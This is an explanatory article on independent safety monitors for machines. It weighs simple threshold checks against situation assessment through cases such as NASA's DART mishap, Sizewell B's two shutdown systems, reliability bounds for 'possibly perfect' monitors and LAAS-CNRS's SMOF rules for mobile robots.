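# Independent safety monitors as a last barrier: simple checks or situation assessment

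## What a last-barrier safety monitor is and what is disputed about it

A safety monitor is a component responsible only for safety. It observes a machine while a separate component, the controller, does the machine's normal work, and it intervenes when a hazard is near. The controller may be a car's driving software, a warehouse robot's planner or a power station's control system. Engineers add a monitor when they cannot show that the controller is free of dangerous faults, as is usually the case with complex software. The idea is old and has many names, including safety bag, safety kernel, guardian agent and emergency layer.

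Hazardous machines usually have several layers of protection, and the last barrier is the one that must act when all the others have failed. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) gives as examples the systems that trip a nuclear reactor and railway signalling that sets its signals to "stop" when it detects a failure. Such layers often use quite basic technology.

Engineers disagree about how much a last barrier should compute. Some want a threshold monitor, which compares a few measurements, or simple calculations from them, with fixed limits. Others want situation assessment, in which the monitor models the surroundings, predicts how they will develop and estimates the risk. The question has become harder to avoid since controllers began to rely on machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception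 Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists four problems with such software: it has no full specification, its inner workings are hard to trace, it has too many possible inputs to test, and it can be wrong with high confidence. Because checks before deployment often fall short, the paper describes monitors that run during operation as a promising addition.

### Observation, decision, intervention

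*Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) describes a monitor as a set of rules of the form "if the platform goes too fast, then brake". To follow this rule, the monitor must observe the platform's speed, decide whether it is too high, and intervene by braking.

The decision step sorts the machine's possible states into safe, warning and catastrophic ones. A catastrophic state violates a safety requirement, and Masson assumes that it is irreversible. The warning states are defined so that the machine must pass through them to get from a safe state to a catastrophic one, and the monitor intervenes while the machine is in a warning state.

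The required width of the buffer depends on the machine's physics and the monitor's delay. As an invented example, a robot with a speed limit can accelerate at 1 m/s², and its monitor needs 0.2 seconds to detect the excess and apply the brakes. In that time the robot can gain another 0.2 m/s, so the monitor has to trigger at least 0.2 m/s below the limit. Masson calls this the margin and derives it from a worst-case analysis of the real machine.

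A safety monitor can intervene by changing the machine's state, for instance by braking. It can also intervene less drastically through an interlock, which only prevents a change, for instance by blocking a command to accelerate, and leaves everything else alone.

### Independent monitors and checks inside the controller

Many designers put safety checks inside the controller. These checks may detect defective sensors or missed deadlines, block a bad request from the planner before it reaches the motors, or test the whole plan against safety constraints. They have access to the controller's maps, plans and intermediate results, and they can order a new plan or a reduced mode of operation. Masson considers them more powerful at detection and recovery than an independent monitor.

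They also share the controller's faults. If the processor freezes, so does the check. Masson describes a design in which, after a violation, the system first attempts a gentle stop, which the controller carries out, and then falls back on a reliable hard stop. The gentle stop is the better manoeuvre, but it is unavailable whenever the controller has failed.

A monitor is independent to the extent that a fault in the controller cannot also disable or mislead it. Independence comes from separating sensors, hardware, software and design, and a monitor can be separate in some of these ways but not others. Masson mentions a tour-guide robot that ran for five months with a monitor on its own hardware. That monitor could observe and do little, but no fault in the main software could affect it. Another monitor in Masson's survey could filter commands to the motors or stop the robot, but it got its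 information about the world from the controller, so the controller's errors could mislead it.

NASA's DART spacecraft (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) is an example of that last arrangement. It was launched on 15 April 2005 to approach another satellite, MUBLCOM, without help from the ground, and it could not receive commands. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the main GPS receiver reported a velocity that was off by about 0.6 m/s, and the navigation software reintroduced that error into its estimates each time it reset, roughly every three minutes. At close range, a video sensor should have supplied an accurate distance to the target. The software would switch that ranging on only after DART flew through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius and 200 metres behind the target. DART missed the sphere by less than two metres, so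 the ranging never switched on.

DART had a collision avoidance function, but its logic depended on the same navigational data source as the guidance system. It activated 1 minute and 23 seconds before the impact but could take no effective action because its figures for distance and speed were wrong. At the moment of collision, DART was flying towards the satellite at 1.5 m/s, while its navigation system placed it 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 m/s. The designers had not anticipated navigational data this inaccurate.

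A simpler avoidance rule using the same measurements would have done no better, and a more sophisticated one probably wouldn't have either, but a separate measurement of range might have helped. Simplicity and independence are therefore different properties, although people tend to argue for them together. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, treat separate sensors for the monitor as good practice. But separate sensors do not guarantee independence, since fog can degrade a camera and a laser scanner at the same time. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, advise designers of self-driving vehicles not to assume that failures are independent, and to study how they correlate, using experimental data where possible.

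### The dispute

Masson describes a disagreement over how sophisticated a safety monitor's analysis of the situation should be. In Masson's account, a sophisticated analysis lets the monitor anticipate danger better and trigger complex recovery actions, but a simpler one is consistent with the concept of an independent monitor that acts as the last barrier. Masson contrasts a supervisor with an internal model of the world with the sensor thresholds used at LAAS, the Toulouse laboratory where Masson wrote the thesis. The thesis builds on the thresholds and keeps the monitor's logic simple because so much depends on it.

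The dispute has lasted because both sentences can be true. The argument for simplicity is that a simple monitor is easier to verify, meaning to show by proof or exhaustive testing that it meets its specification. A rule with two inputs and one comparison has few places where an error could go unnoticed. Terrosi and colleagues give the usual reasoning that the monitor should ideally be much simpler than the controller, so that engineers who have verified it can be highly confident in its reliability, whatever doubts remain about the controller.

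Winther and Fredriksen consider an AI controller backed by a simple, well-verified safety layer. When the AI behaves oddly, it trips the safety layer, and the machine stops too often. They count that as a reliability problem, which usually needs much less rigorous evidence than a safety problem. For collision avoidance in cars, they propose laser or radar sensing with simple rule-based logic.

They also distinguish a monitor that checks the AI's commands from one that watches the state of the machine. A command monitor rejects any command its rules do not accept, even one better than a conventional algorithm would have produced, so it limits how smart the AI can be. A state monitor can wait until the last possible moment to intervene, as long as the state changes slowly enough for the intervention to work.

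The case for simple checks is weakest for cars. Ferreira and colleagues also call simplicity a key characteristic of safety monitors, but they show where simple sensing is not enough. For a mobile robot in a standard industrial setting, the monitor only needs to compare the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects. An emergency braking system on a road should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for another moving vehicle, and a laser signal does not contain the information needed to distinguish them. They call a car that stops for every object "too conservative". This objection looks right for open roads, where a rule that brakes for everything would probably soon prove unworkable.

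The alternative may require the monitor to use a neural network itself, for example to find pedestrians in camera images. But unreliable neural networks are a large part of the reason for having a monitor, so someone would have to verify the monitor's network or find another reason to trust it.

### A worked example: a wall or a person

A small calculation with illustrative figures quantifies the disagreement. A robot is moving toward a wall at 1 m/s. Its monitor takes 0.2 seconds to react, and its brakes slow it at 1 m/s².

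During the reaction time the robot covers 0.2 metres. Braking from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), here 0.5 metres. So the robot needs

0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 metres.

Now suppose that the object ahead may be a person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and one second to brake, 1.2 seconds in all, and in that time the person covers 1.2 metres. The robot needs

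0.7 + 1.2 = 1.9 metres.

A threshold monitor whose sensor measures only distance has to treat every object as if it could be a person. At full speed it must keep the robot 1.9 metres away from everything, including walls, shelves and parked trolleys. A monitor that can distinguish a wall from a person may let the robot come within 0.7 metres of the wall before braking. In a crowded warehouse, the 1.2-metre difference could determine whether the robot is worth having.

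The gain depends on the monitor recognising objects correctly. If it classifies a walking person as a wall and waits until the gap is 0.7 metres before braking, the robot and the person collide about 0.36 seconds later. The robot is still moving at roughly 0.84 m/s because the brakes have barely begun to work. The threshold monitor cannot make this mistake, because it does not classify objects.

A distance threshold can vary with the robot's speed instead of being fixed, which lets the robot approach an unidentified object slowly. At 0.7 metres, it could still move at about 0.36 m/s and stop in time if the object turned out to be a walking person. This limit is still a simple calculation from a few measurements, and it recovers part of the lost usefulness. The robot can move slowly towards the wall but must stop 0.2 metres away, because a walking person would cover that distance while the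 monitor reacts.

### Coverage, false alarms and permissiveness

Coverage is the share of hazardous situations arising in operation that the monitor both detects and resolves. If the monitor detects an obstacle but the vehicle still hits it, Terrosi and colleagues count a failure. They measure coverage as the number of crashes the monitor prevents divided by the number the controller would have caused on its own.

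Coverage leads to a simple formula for accidents:

accident rate = rate of hazards × (1 − coverage).

If a controller lets ten hazardous situations arise in every 1,000 hours and the monitor has a coverage of 0.95, the expected accident rate is 0.5 per 1,000 hours. With a coverage of 0.99, it is 0.1. The formula appeals to people who test these systems because estimating the two factors separately takes far less testing than observing enough rare accidents to measure the rate directly.

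Terrosi and colleagues set out this reasoning to warn against it. Coverage depends on which hazards the controller lets through, and in their simulated car it changed as the controller learned. The multiplication is sound for one controller in one environment, but it is a mistake to reuse an old coverage figure for a new controller.

The formula also leaves out accidents that the monitor causes. A false alarm is an alert or intervention when none was needed, and a car that brakes hard unnecessarily may be hit from behind. Terrosi and colleagues define the false alarm rate as the share of safe moments in which the monitor raises an alert. Because a reasonably good machine is in a safe state nearly all the time, even a tiny rate can be a nuisance. A monitor that makes ten checks a second and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 safe checks will stop the machine about every three hours.

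Permissiveness is the degree to which a monitor leaves the system free to do its useful work. LAAS-CNRS describes it as the ability to ensure safety without reducing the system's functionalities. False alarms reduce permissiveness, but so do correct interventions, because they also interrupt useful work. When the robot brakes 1.9 metres from a wall, that is a false alarm in hindsight, even though the monitor followed its rule perfectly. Masson notes that work on the Large Hadron Collider's protection system aimed to reduce false alarms but did not explicitly consider the availability lost when the system was right to shut the machine down.

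Masson defines permissiveness in a form that software can check. Without some such requirement, a monitor that kept the brakes on permanently would count as an excellent design. In the strict version, the machine must still be able to get from every non-catastrophic state to every other one with the monitor in place. In the weaker version, it only has to be able to reach each of those states from its starting point. An emergency stop that permanently immobilizes the robot can meet the weaker requirement but not the strict one.

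### When stopping does harm

In the cases so far, stopping has only lost time and made the machine less useful. A threshold monitor suits these cases because stopping is a safe response, and the monitor only has to determine when to trigger it. Some machines have no single safe response, and even a factory robot does not always have one.

Masson gives the example of a robot that has pinned a person against an object. If the monitor shuts the robot down, the person stays stuck and the injury gets worse. The case comes from accident records. Malm, Viitaniemi and colleagues (2010), in *Safety of interactive robotics*, found 25 severe robot accidents in Finnish databases, most of which involved crushing a person against a rigid object. *Safety Issues in Human Robot Interactions* cites another classification, in which 56% of injuries were pinch injuries and 44% were impact injuries. The pinch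 injuries were apparently more serious.

Malm and colleagues write that moving the robot away and releasing the pressure may save lives. They add that practice at the time typically forbade active movement after a collision without human supervision, so safety requirements would have to be changed or reinterpreted to allow such a release. The caution is understandable, because a robot that moves by itself after an accident can hurt a second person, or the same one again. To release somebody safely, the monitor needs some basis for choosing a direction, which a distance threshold does not provide. This supports the case for situation assessment, though perhaps less than it first appears, because in some layouts a fixed rule such as "reverse the last movement" might be enough.

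The difficulty is clearer for a helicopter in flight, which cannot simply switch off. Masson describes a safety system that carries a library of precomputed emergency trajectories. When one is needed, the system selects it from the library instead of planning a new escape. The designers therefore do not have to certify the whole planner, but they must still certify the component that flies the chosen trajectory and guarantee that the trajectory ends in a safe state.

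## Sizewell B: a simple shutdown system behind a complex one

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the east coast of England, has a pressurised water reactor with two separate shutdown systems. The primary system is complicated and runs on software. The secondary system does less and is hard-wired, meaning it uses directly connected switches and circuits instead of software. In the early 1990s, regulators and engineers argued over how far to trust the software. That question was hard to settle, and the difficulty later led to a mathematical argument for keeping a last barrier simple.

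### What the two systems do

Both systems are safety monitors, and either can trip the reactor, or shut it down automatically. A trip drops control rods into the core, where they absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. Both systems act when measured signals from the plant leave defined limits, according to Betts and Welbourne's *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (1992). So the primary system, despite its size, is also a threshold monitor.

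Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* lists 16 trip parameters, apparently those of the primary shutdown system. Instruments measure many of these directly, such as the neutron flux (which indicates power), the pressure and flow of the cooling water, and the water level in the steam generators. The software calculates others, including the power per metre of fuel rod and the margin before steam begins to insulate the fuel from the water.

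The secondary system has its own sensors, logic equipment and trip switchgear (Percival and Bradbury, 1992, *The engineering specification, design and implementation of the Sizewell B reactor secondary*), so it avoids the shared-data weakness of the DART spacecraft. But it covers fewer faults than the primary system. In Hansard (1989), the official record of the British Parliament, a minister explained that the primary would protect against all faults and the secondary against "the less unlikely faults", which are the ones engineers expect more often.

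Each system has four redundant sets of equipment and acts when at least two of them signal the need. One broken set cannot trip the reactor alone, and the other three can still trip it if that set fails to respond.

A report quoted in Shape of Code's *Street cred has no place in guidelines for nuclear power stations* (2013) puts the primary's protection software at around 100,000 unique lines. Each of the four sets also needs about 100,000 lines of configuration and calibration data. Welbourne's *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* gives about 40,000 lines for the protection software of France's 1,300-megawatt reactors. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) attributes the primary's complexity to functions beyond a simple trip, such as testing its own hardware and managing its redundant parts to stay available.

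Nobody thought it plausible to claim that such a program was free of faults. Littlewood and Rushby report that the primary instead had to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10⁻³, meaning at most one failure per thousand occasions that call for a shutdown. They give no such number for the secondary, and write only that its simplicity might have supported a claim that it had no design faults. *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) found that both systems met their reliability requirements. Common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several redundant parts together, limited the reliability that could be claimed for the systems more than random breakdowns did.

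### The dispute over the software

In Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister promised that the regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, would not let the software operate without an acceptable safety case. The inspectorate wanted proof of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and testing from prototype to finished product.

According to The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992), official advisers feared by the summer of 1992 that software this complex would contain undetected design faults. They also feared that the back-up did not cover every fault the software was meant to handle. The inspectorate asked the station's owner, Nuclear Electric, to consider extending the back-up. A company spokesman denied that it was inadequate.

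Wilkie (1993), in *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell*, reports that the British Computer Society joined the criticism the following January. It called depending on every item in a 100,000-line program "unsatisfactory" and suggested upgrading the hard-wired system. Nuclear Electric's control and instrumentation manager replied that the safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly.

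That reply is fair, but its strength depends on how often the fault occurs. If a fault occurred once a year and only the primary could stop it, at 10⁻³ failures per demand, it would go unstopped about once in 1,000 years, which is far too often for a reactor. If the fault occurred once in 10,000 years, it would go unstopped about once in 10 million years. (This is the accident formula from the introduction, with a coverage of 0.999.) So it makes sense to back up only the frequent faults, provided that the rare ones really are rare and the software achieves 10⁻³.

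The critics do not seem to have changed the primary's design. In March 1993 a minister told Parliament that the inspectorate was already addressing every safety issue the society had raised, and that Nuclear Electric saw no need for changes (Hansard, 1993). But the regulators did require extensive evidence about the software. Canadian regulators had questioned the shutdown software at their Darlington station late in its development, which left the builders with a great deal of extra work. Welbourne writes that the British regulators had learnt from this. They required reviews of documents and code, independent assessment, code analysis, and a demonstration that the program in the machines matched the source code.

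Later British designs still include hard-wired back-ups. EDF Energy's *I&C Tools, Development Process and Substantiation* describes a Non-Computerised Safety System for the UK EPR reactor. In the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor, the hard-wired system has a higher safety class than the main protection system, and ONR, the present regulator, sees strong potential in that arrangement.

### Why the failure rates of two complex systems do not multiply

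A reactor needs two protection systems because engineers cannot show that one is reliable enough. Regulators typically want releases of radioactivity to occur less than about once in a million years. Welbourne points out that some faults, such as a loss of feedwater, can happen up to ten times a year, so protection must fail on fewer than one in ten million demands (10⁻⁷). But engineers cannot justify a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ per demand for any single system, however much redundancy it has, because a human error in its requirements, design or manufacture can affect all its parts.

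Littlewood and Rushby explain that when a demand defeats one system, it is more likely to defeat the other, even if separate teams built them, because some demands are harder to handle than others. If each system fails on one demand in 1,000, it is therefore wrong to multiply the two rates and conclude that both will fail together on one demand in a million.

Suppose that one demand in 100 is hard, and that each system fails on one hard demand in ten and never on an easy one. Each system then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. If their failures on hard demands are otherwise independent, both fail on one hard demand in 100, which is one demand in 10,000 overall. Multiplying their overall failure rates would give one in a million, which is a hundred times too low.

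The general formula, which Littlewood and Rushby take from earlier work, is

probability that both fail = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB).

Here pA and pB are the two systems' average failure probabilities, and θA and θB are their chances of failing on a particular demand. The covariance, Cov, measures the extent to which the same demands are difficult for both systems. In the example it is 0.000099, which is nearly all of the probability that both systems fail. Assessors typically don't know the covariance and cannot easily estimate it.

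Building two different systems can still help a lot. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus flight controls built this way have flown for many years with apparently no critical failure. But an assessor can't infer from that record how much a particular pair of systems gains from being different.

The nuclear industry has sometimes been more willing to multiply failure probabilities. Welbourne accepts this when two systems are sufficiently different, and understands that Darlington's two computer-based shutdown systems are treated as independent. At about 10⁻⁴ each, their joint failure probability would be 10⁻⁸. Using different computers and programming languages probably makes shared faults less likely, but it does not show that the covariance between failures is zero, and even a very small positive covariance would raise the joint probability well above 10⁻⁸.

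### A system that may have no fault at all

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by estimating the chance that the simple system contains any fault that could ever make it fail, rather than how often it fails. They call a system with no such fault "perfect", and one that might have none "possibly perfect".

It can be believable to claim that a very simple device is perfect, but not that 100,000 lines of code are. Engineers can write down exactly what the simple device must do, prove that the design does it, and test the result. They may still have made a mistake in the proof, so an assessor might be 99% sure that the device is perfect. One way to understand the remaining 1% is that, of all the devices the same development process might have produced for this task, one in 100 would contain a fault.

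Either the complex system (A) or the simple one (B) can shut the reactor down, so a demand for shutdown goes unanswered only if both fail. This never happens if B is perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. A demand therefore goes unanswered only if A fails on it and B is imperfect.

These two events are independent in a way that two failures are not. Whether B contains a fault is already settled before the demand arrives, and the answer is the same for every demand. Learning that B has a fault somewhere gives no information about whether A will fail on this occasion. The probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

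probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ pA × pB,

where pA is now A's probability of failure on demand and pB is the probability that B is imperfect.

If A fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the bound is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶, or one failure in a million demands.

The result is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that B is perfect and the pair never misses a demand, and a 1% chance that B is imperfect and the pair is, on the worst-case assumption, no better than A alone. Someone responsible for a particular reactor has one of these two systems and doesn't know which. The average is still the right figure for weighing the risk in advance, but an operator who watched one station for long enough would not observe that failure rate.

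### What the bound assumes

The bound covers only design failures. Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware breakdowns, which engineers understand better and can add separately. The two systems must share very little equipment, and the secondary system must handle every demand in the calculation. At Sizewell B, the secondary system covers only the more frequent faults, so the argument could apply only to those.

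The formula also treats pA and pB as known, but in practice assessors only have beliefs about them, and these beliefs can be linked. If A fails a test, an assessor may wonder whether the engineers misunderstood what a safe reactor requires, which would be a reason to doubt B too.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term C, the probability of a fault common to both systems:

probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

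They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. With their own cautious figures of 10⁻³ for pA and 10⁻² for pB, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

Adding the same C to the earlier case raises the bound elevenfold, from 10⁻⁶ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Cutting B's chance of imperfection tenfold, to 0.1%, would only lower the bound to about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. Past a certain point, simplifying the last barrier further barely reduces the bound, and it is more useful to work on whatever the two systems have in common.

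*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives another method, which does not need C. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴. The doubts of 5% and 10% add to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the pair fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. A regulator might reasonably prefer a weaker claim with less doubt.

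### Where the 1% comes from

The two numbers in the product come from very different kinds of evidence. Engineers can test A with randomly chosen demands that match those of real operation. Littlewood and Rushby consider this feasible for failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴ per demand. By ordinary statistics, 95% confidence in that figure requires about 30,000 tests without a failure.

No such test measures the chance that B is imperfect, because there is only one B and it either has a fault or doesn't. Even a long run of successful tests cannot establish the claim, though a failure in final testing would refute it. The 1% has to come from judgement about the proof, the tools, the tests and the simplicity of the design. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but admit that nobody has experience making such assessments and that they have "little idea" what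 values would emerge in practice.

This is the weakest part of the argument. Two honest assessors could disagree by a factor of ten about the same device, and the bound would change by the same factor. Even so, the argument shows how simplicity helps. Assessors can examine everything relevant to their judgement in a small device, which they could not do for the primary's software. For cases where perfection is still too much to claim, *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, considers a simple system that is only "quasi-perfect".

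### Needless action and wrong requirements

A second shutdown system also gives the reactor a second way to stop for no reason. Littlewood and Rushby include such needless actions and then extend the analysis to monitors on aircraft, where a complex controller does the work and a simple monitor can only raise an alarm. They derive one bound for each kind of error:

rate of missed dangers ≤ shared faults + (controller's failure rate × chance that the monitor is imperfect at detecting danger)

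rate of needless alarms ≤ shared faults + (false alarm rate of an imperfect monitor × chance that it is imperfect at staying silent)

Much of the protection against missed dangers comes from the controller's own reliability, and a monitor with a 10⁻³ chance of being imperfect already reduces the risk greatly. Needless alarms, however, come only from the monitor. If a needless alarm is dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the monitor's chance of imperfection may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶, unless testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise one.

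They illustrate the danger with American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went into a series of stalls on 12 May 1997. An onboard monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign that one of the aircraft's data connections had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while as they tried to recover.

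The monitor had followed its rule exactly, so a proof that it compared the roll rate correctly with 40 would have been valid but would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong idea for the link between a measurement and the event it is supposed to indicate. That link works better on some occasions than others, so it has a failure rate like any complex system, and the multiplication no longer applies.

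This limits the case for simplicity. One of the remedies they suggest for Flight 903 is a more sophisticated diagnosis that combines several sensors, which is a step towards situation assessment.

Choosing a better measurement is sometimes enough to improve a simple monitor. On 8 February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Commands from a faulty control computer were not reaching the fuel pumps. A separate device monitored for low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, but this made the alarm depend on the computers it was supposed to check. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which is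 still a simple check and could have given a warning much earlier in the flight.

### Why a reactor suits fixed limits

Measurements are unusually closely linked to danger in a reactor, because too much neutron flux or too little coolant flow is either the hazard itself or a direct cause of it. Instruments measure these quantities directly, so the monitor doesn't need machine perception. The quantities are also few compared with the things that can appear in front of a car. Welbourne estimates that about 80 conventional logic diagrams can represent the protection logic of a pressurised water reactor, and says the individual functions are usually not very complex.

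The reactor also has a known safe state, with the rods in the core and the fuel under cooling water. Staying in that state requires continued cooling, because radioactive fission products in the fuel keep decaying and producing heat after the chain reaction stops. Immediately after a shutdown, this heat is roughly 6 to 7% of the reactor's full heat output. It falls to around 1% within several hours and then declines slowly. Without cooling, it is enough to boil off the water and melt the fuel. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but three cores melted because the tsunami had disabled the power supplies for cooling.

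Both protection systems at Sizewell B therefore start other safety equipment as well as tripping the reactor. This still doesn't require a forecast. Welbourne explains that the choice of pumps and valves depends on which signals are outside their limits, so engineers can work out the responses in advance and wire them in.

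## Two mobile robots guarded by threshold rules

A mobile robot faces more kinds of danger than a reactor, and it gets little work done if it stops for all of them. Researchers at LAAS-CNRS developed SMOF, the Safety MOnitoring Framework, to find threshold rules that keep a robot safe and still let it work.

The process starts with a list of hazards. For each hazard that the monitor could prevent, engineers write a safety invariant, a condition that must always hold, such as "the speed stays below the limit". They then describe what the monitor can measure and what it can do. Software searches for rules that maintain the invariant while still letting the robot do its work. A final step checks that the rules for different hazards don't conflict. Masson applied this process to an airport robot and reviewed an earlier application to a factory robot.

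### The hazards of a robot on a runway

The French company Sterela was developing a four-wheeled robot to measure the brightness of runway lights. The International Civil Aviation Organization recommends measuring it every month. People do this work at night, typically between 1 and 4 a.m., and looking at intense lights in the dark can strain their eyes. The robot carries its light sensor on a support that sticks out to the right. It drives along a row of lamps at up to 1.4 m/s, with the sensor passing 15 to 20 centimetres above them. An operator supervises the robot with a tablet from the end of the runway but cannot see it.

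Masson used the HAZOP-UML method to find the hazards. The analyst draws a diagram of every step in the mission and uses guide words such as "no" or "other than" to ask how each step could go wrong. For example, applying "other than" to the step "load the map" gives "the operator loads the wrong map", after which the robot might drive through a prohibited zone.

The method produced 1,623 possible deviations. Of these, 226 had a meaningful interpretation and 97 could do harm. These 97 reduced to ten hazards, of which the monitor could address only four. Operating rules covered five others, for instance by requiring the control tower to confirm that no plane will use the runway. The last hazard, debris falling from the robot, had to be addressed in its mechanical design.

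The four hazards left for the monitor gave four invariants:

- The robot must not exceed a maximum speed.
- The operator must know the robot's location at all times.
- The robot must not enter a prohibited zone.
- The robot must not collide with an obstacle, including a lamp.

The rule about location replaced an earlier plan for the robot to drive itself off the runway if a plane had to make an emergency landing. Relying on this would have required certifying the navigation, sensors, motors and battery, and the robot cannot measure its battery charge precisely. Masson proposed that the operator, who would have time to walk over, fetch the robot instead. This works as long as the operator knows where the robot is, so the robot reports its position regularly and the monitor stops it as soon as communication fails.

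### How the search works

The speed rule is the simplest example. SMOF divides the robot's speed into three ranges, which match the states described in the introduction: safe below the margin, warning within it, and catastrophic at or above the limit. The engineers also tell the tool that the speed cannot jump from the safe range straight to the catastrophic one.

The only available intervention is braking, which prevents the speed from rising into the next range. It works reliably only if the robot has just entered the margin. If the robot has been there for a while, its speed may already be just below the limit, and the brakes would act too late. SMOF treats recent entry into the margin as a precondition of the intervention.

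A strategy specifies which interventions, if any, the monitor applies in each warning state. SMOF looks for strategies with two properties, written here in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system can develop:

safety: AG(¬cata)

permissiveness: AG(EF(s)), for every non-catastrophic state s

AG means "always, whatever happens", and EF means "eventually, by at least one route". The safety formula requires that the robot never enter a catastrophic state. The permissiveness formula is the strict version from the introduction, in which every non-catastrophic state stays reachable. A program called a model checker tests these formulas by exploring every sequence of states the model allows.

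For the speed rule, SMOF finds the obvious strategy, which is to brake in the margin. Other rules are harder because the number of candidate strategies grows quickly with the number of interventions and warning states. A monitor with k interventions can apply any of 2ᵏ combinations in each warning state, so n warning states give 2ᵏⁿ strategies. The speed rule has one intervention and one warning state, so it has only two candidate strategies.

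### Why braking is not enough for a mobile arm

The robot from the German company KUKA is an arm mounted on a wheeled platform. It picks up and carries objects in a factory it shares with workers. A hazard analysis gave 13 invariants, and the monitor could handle seven of them. One was that the arm must not be extended while the platform moves faster than a set speed.

The monitor observes the speed, divided into the same three ranges as before, and whether the arm is folded or extended beyond the platform. This gives six states, and only high speed with an extended arm is catastrophic.

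If the monitor can only brake, it has to do so whenever the speed enters the margin, whether the arm is extended or folded. If it didn't brake with the arm folded, the platform could accelerate past the limit and the arm could then extend, leaving the brakes too little time to reduce the speed. This strategy is safe, but the platform can never go faster than the limit, even if its arm stays folded for the whole journey. SMOF therefore finds no strategy that satisfies both requirements.

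This could make trips take much longer in practice. As an invented example, suppose the limit is 0.3 m/s and the platform could otherwise travel at 1 m/s. A 60-metre trip would take at least 200 seconds instead of 60.

Masson then describes what happens when the monitor gets a second intervention, which blocks a folded arm from extending. SMOF now finds exactly one strategy:

| Platform speed | Arm folded | Arm extended |
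|---|---|---|
| Below the margin | No intervention | No intervention |
| Within the margin | Block the arm | Brake |
| Above the limit | Block the arm | Catastrophic, never reached |

The platform can now travel fast with its arm folded and use the arm when it moves slowly. The monitor already blocks the arm in the margin because braking might come too late if the arm extended there. *SMOF* (Masson, 2016) defines the whole model in five declarations (two variables, the catastrophic state and two interventions), few enough for an engineer to check by eye.

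The monitor became more permissive without any better assessment of its surroundings. It still compares a speed with fixed limits and checks the position of an arm. This weakens the argument that only situation assessment can make a monitor less restrictive, at least for hazards that depend on the robot's own movements.

A new intervention still costs money, because the builders may have to add an actuator, make an existing one more reliable, or write another function to a high safety standard. Masson also questions whether the robot needs to travel fast. SMOF's strict requirement treats every harmless state as useful, but a robot that does its job slowly may never need some of them. Masson therefore developed a way to define permissiveness by the functions the robot must perform. If fast travel is not one of them, braking alone could be enough.

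### Telling a lamp from a person

The collision rule for the airport robot was much harder, because the robot has to go very close to some obstacles. Its light sensor must pass directly above the lamps, but the robot must stay away from people.

The initial design had two laser scanners low on the platform. They could detect a lamp or a person but not the object's height. A monitor with only these lasers would have to keep everything away from the light sensor, so the robot could never measure a lamp.

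The solution was a third laser scanner, mounted higher on the sensor's support. If a low laser detects an object and the higher one does not, the object is at most about 20 centimetres tall and can pass beneath the sensor. If the higher one detects it too, the monitor treats it as a possible person. This very limited form of situation assessment divides objects into two kinds, as the wall-or-person example in the introduction required, but uses a second measurement instead of a neural network.

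The extra laser was still not enough. If the monitor could only intervene with a full stop, it would halt the robot at every lamp, because each lamp is close enough to hit. Most robots should leave a warning state quickly, but this one has to work in it. Masson and Sterela's engineers went through several rounds before finding an intervention that would prevent a collision and that Sterela could build reliably. It stops the robot from turning further right, towards the lamps, but lets it continue along the row. The monitor therefore intervenes the whole time the robot is measuring.

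SMOF found this strategy in a simplified model with one obstacle, represented as a point. The model has 16 warning states and two interventions, which gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, candidate strategies. SMOF can rule out large groups of them without testing each one. Its output was 16 lines of state definitions, which Masson simplified by hand into two rules. The robot stops when a tall object or one of unknown height is close, and it stops turning right when a low object is in the sensor's area.

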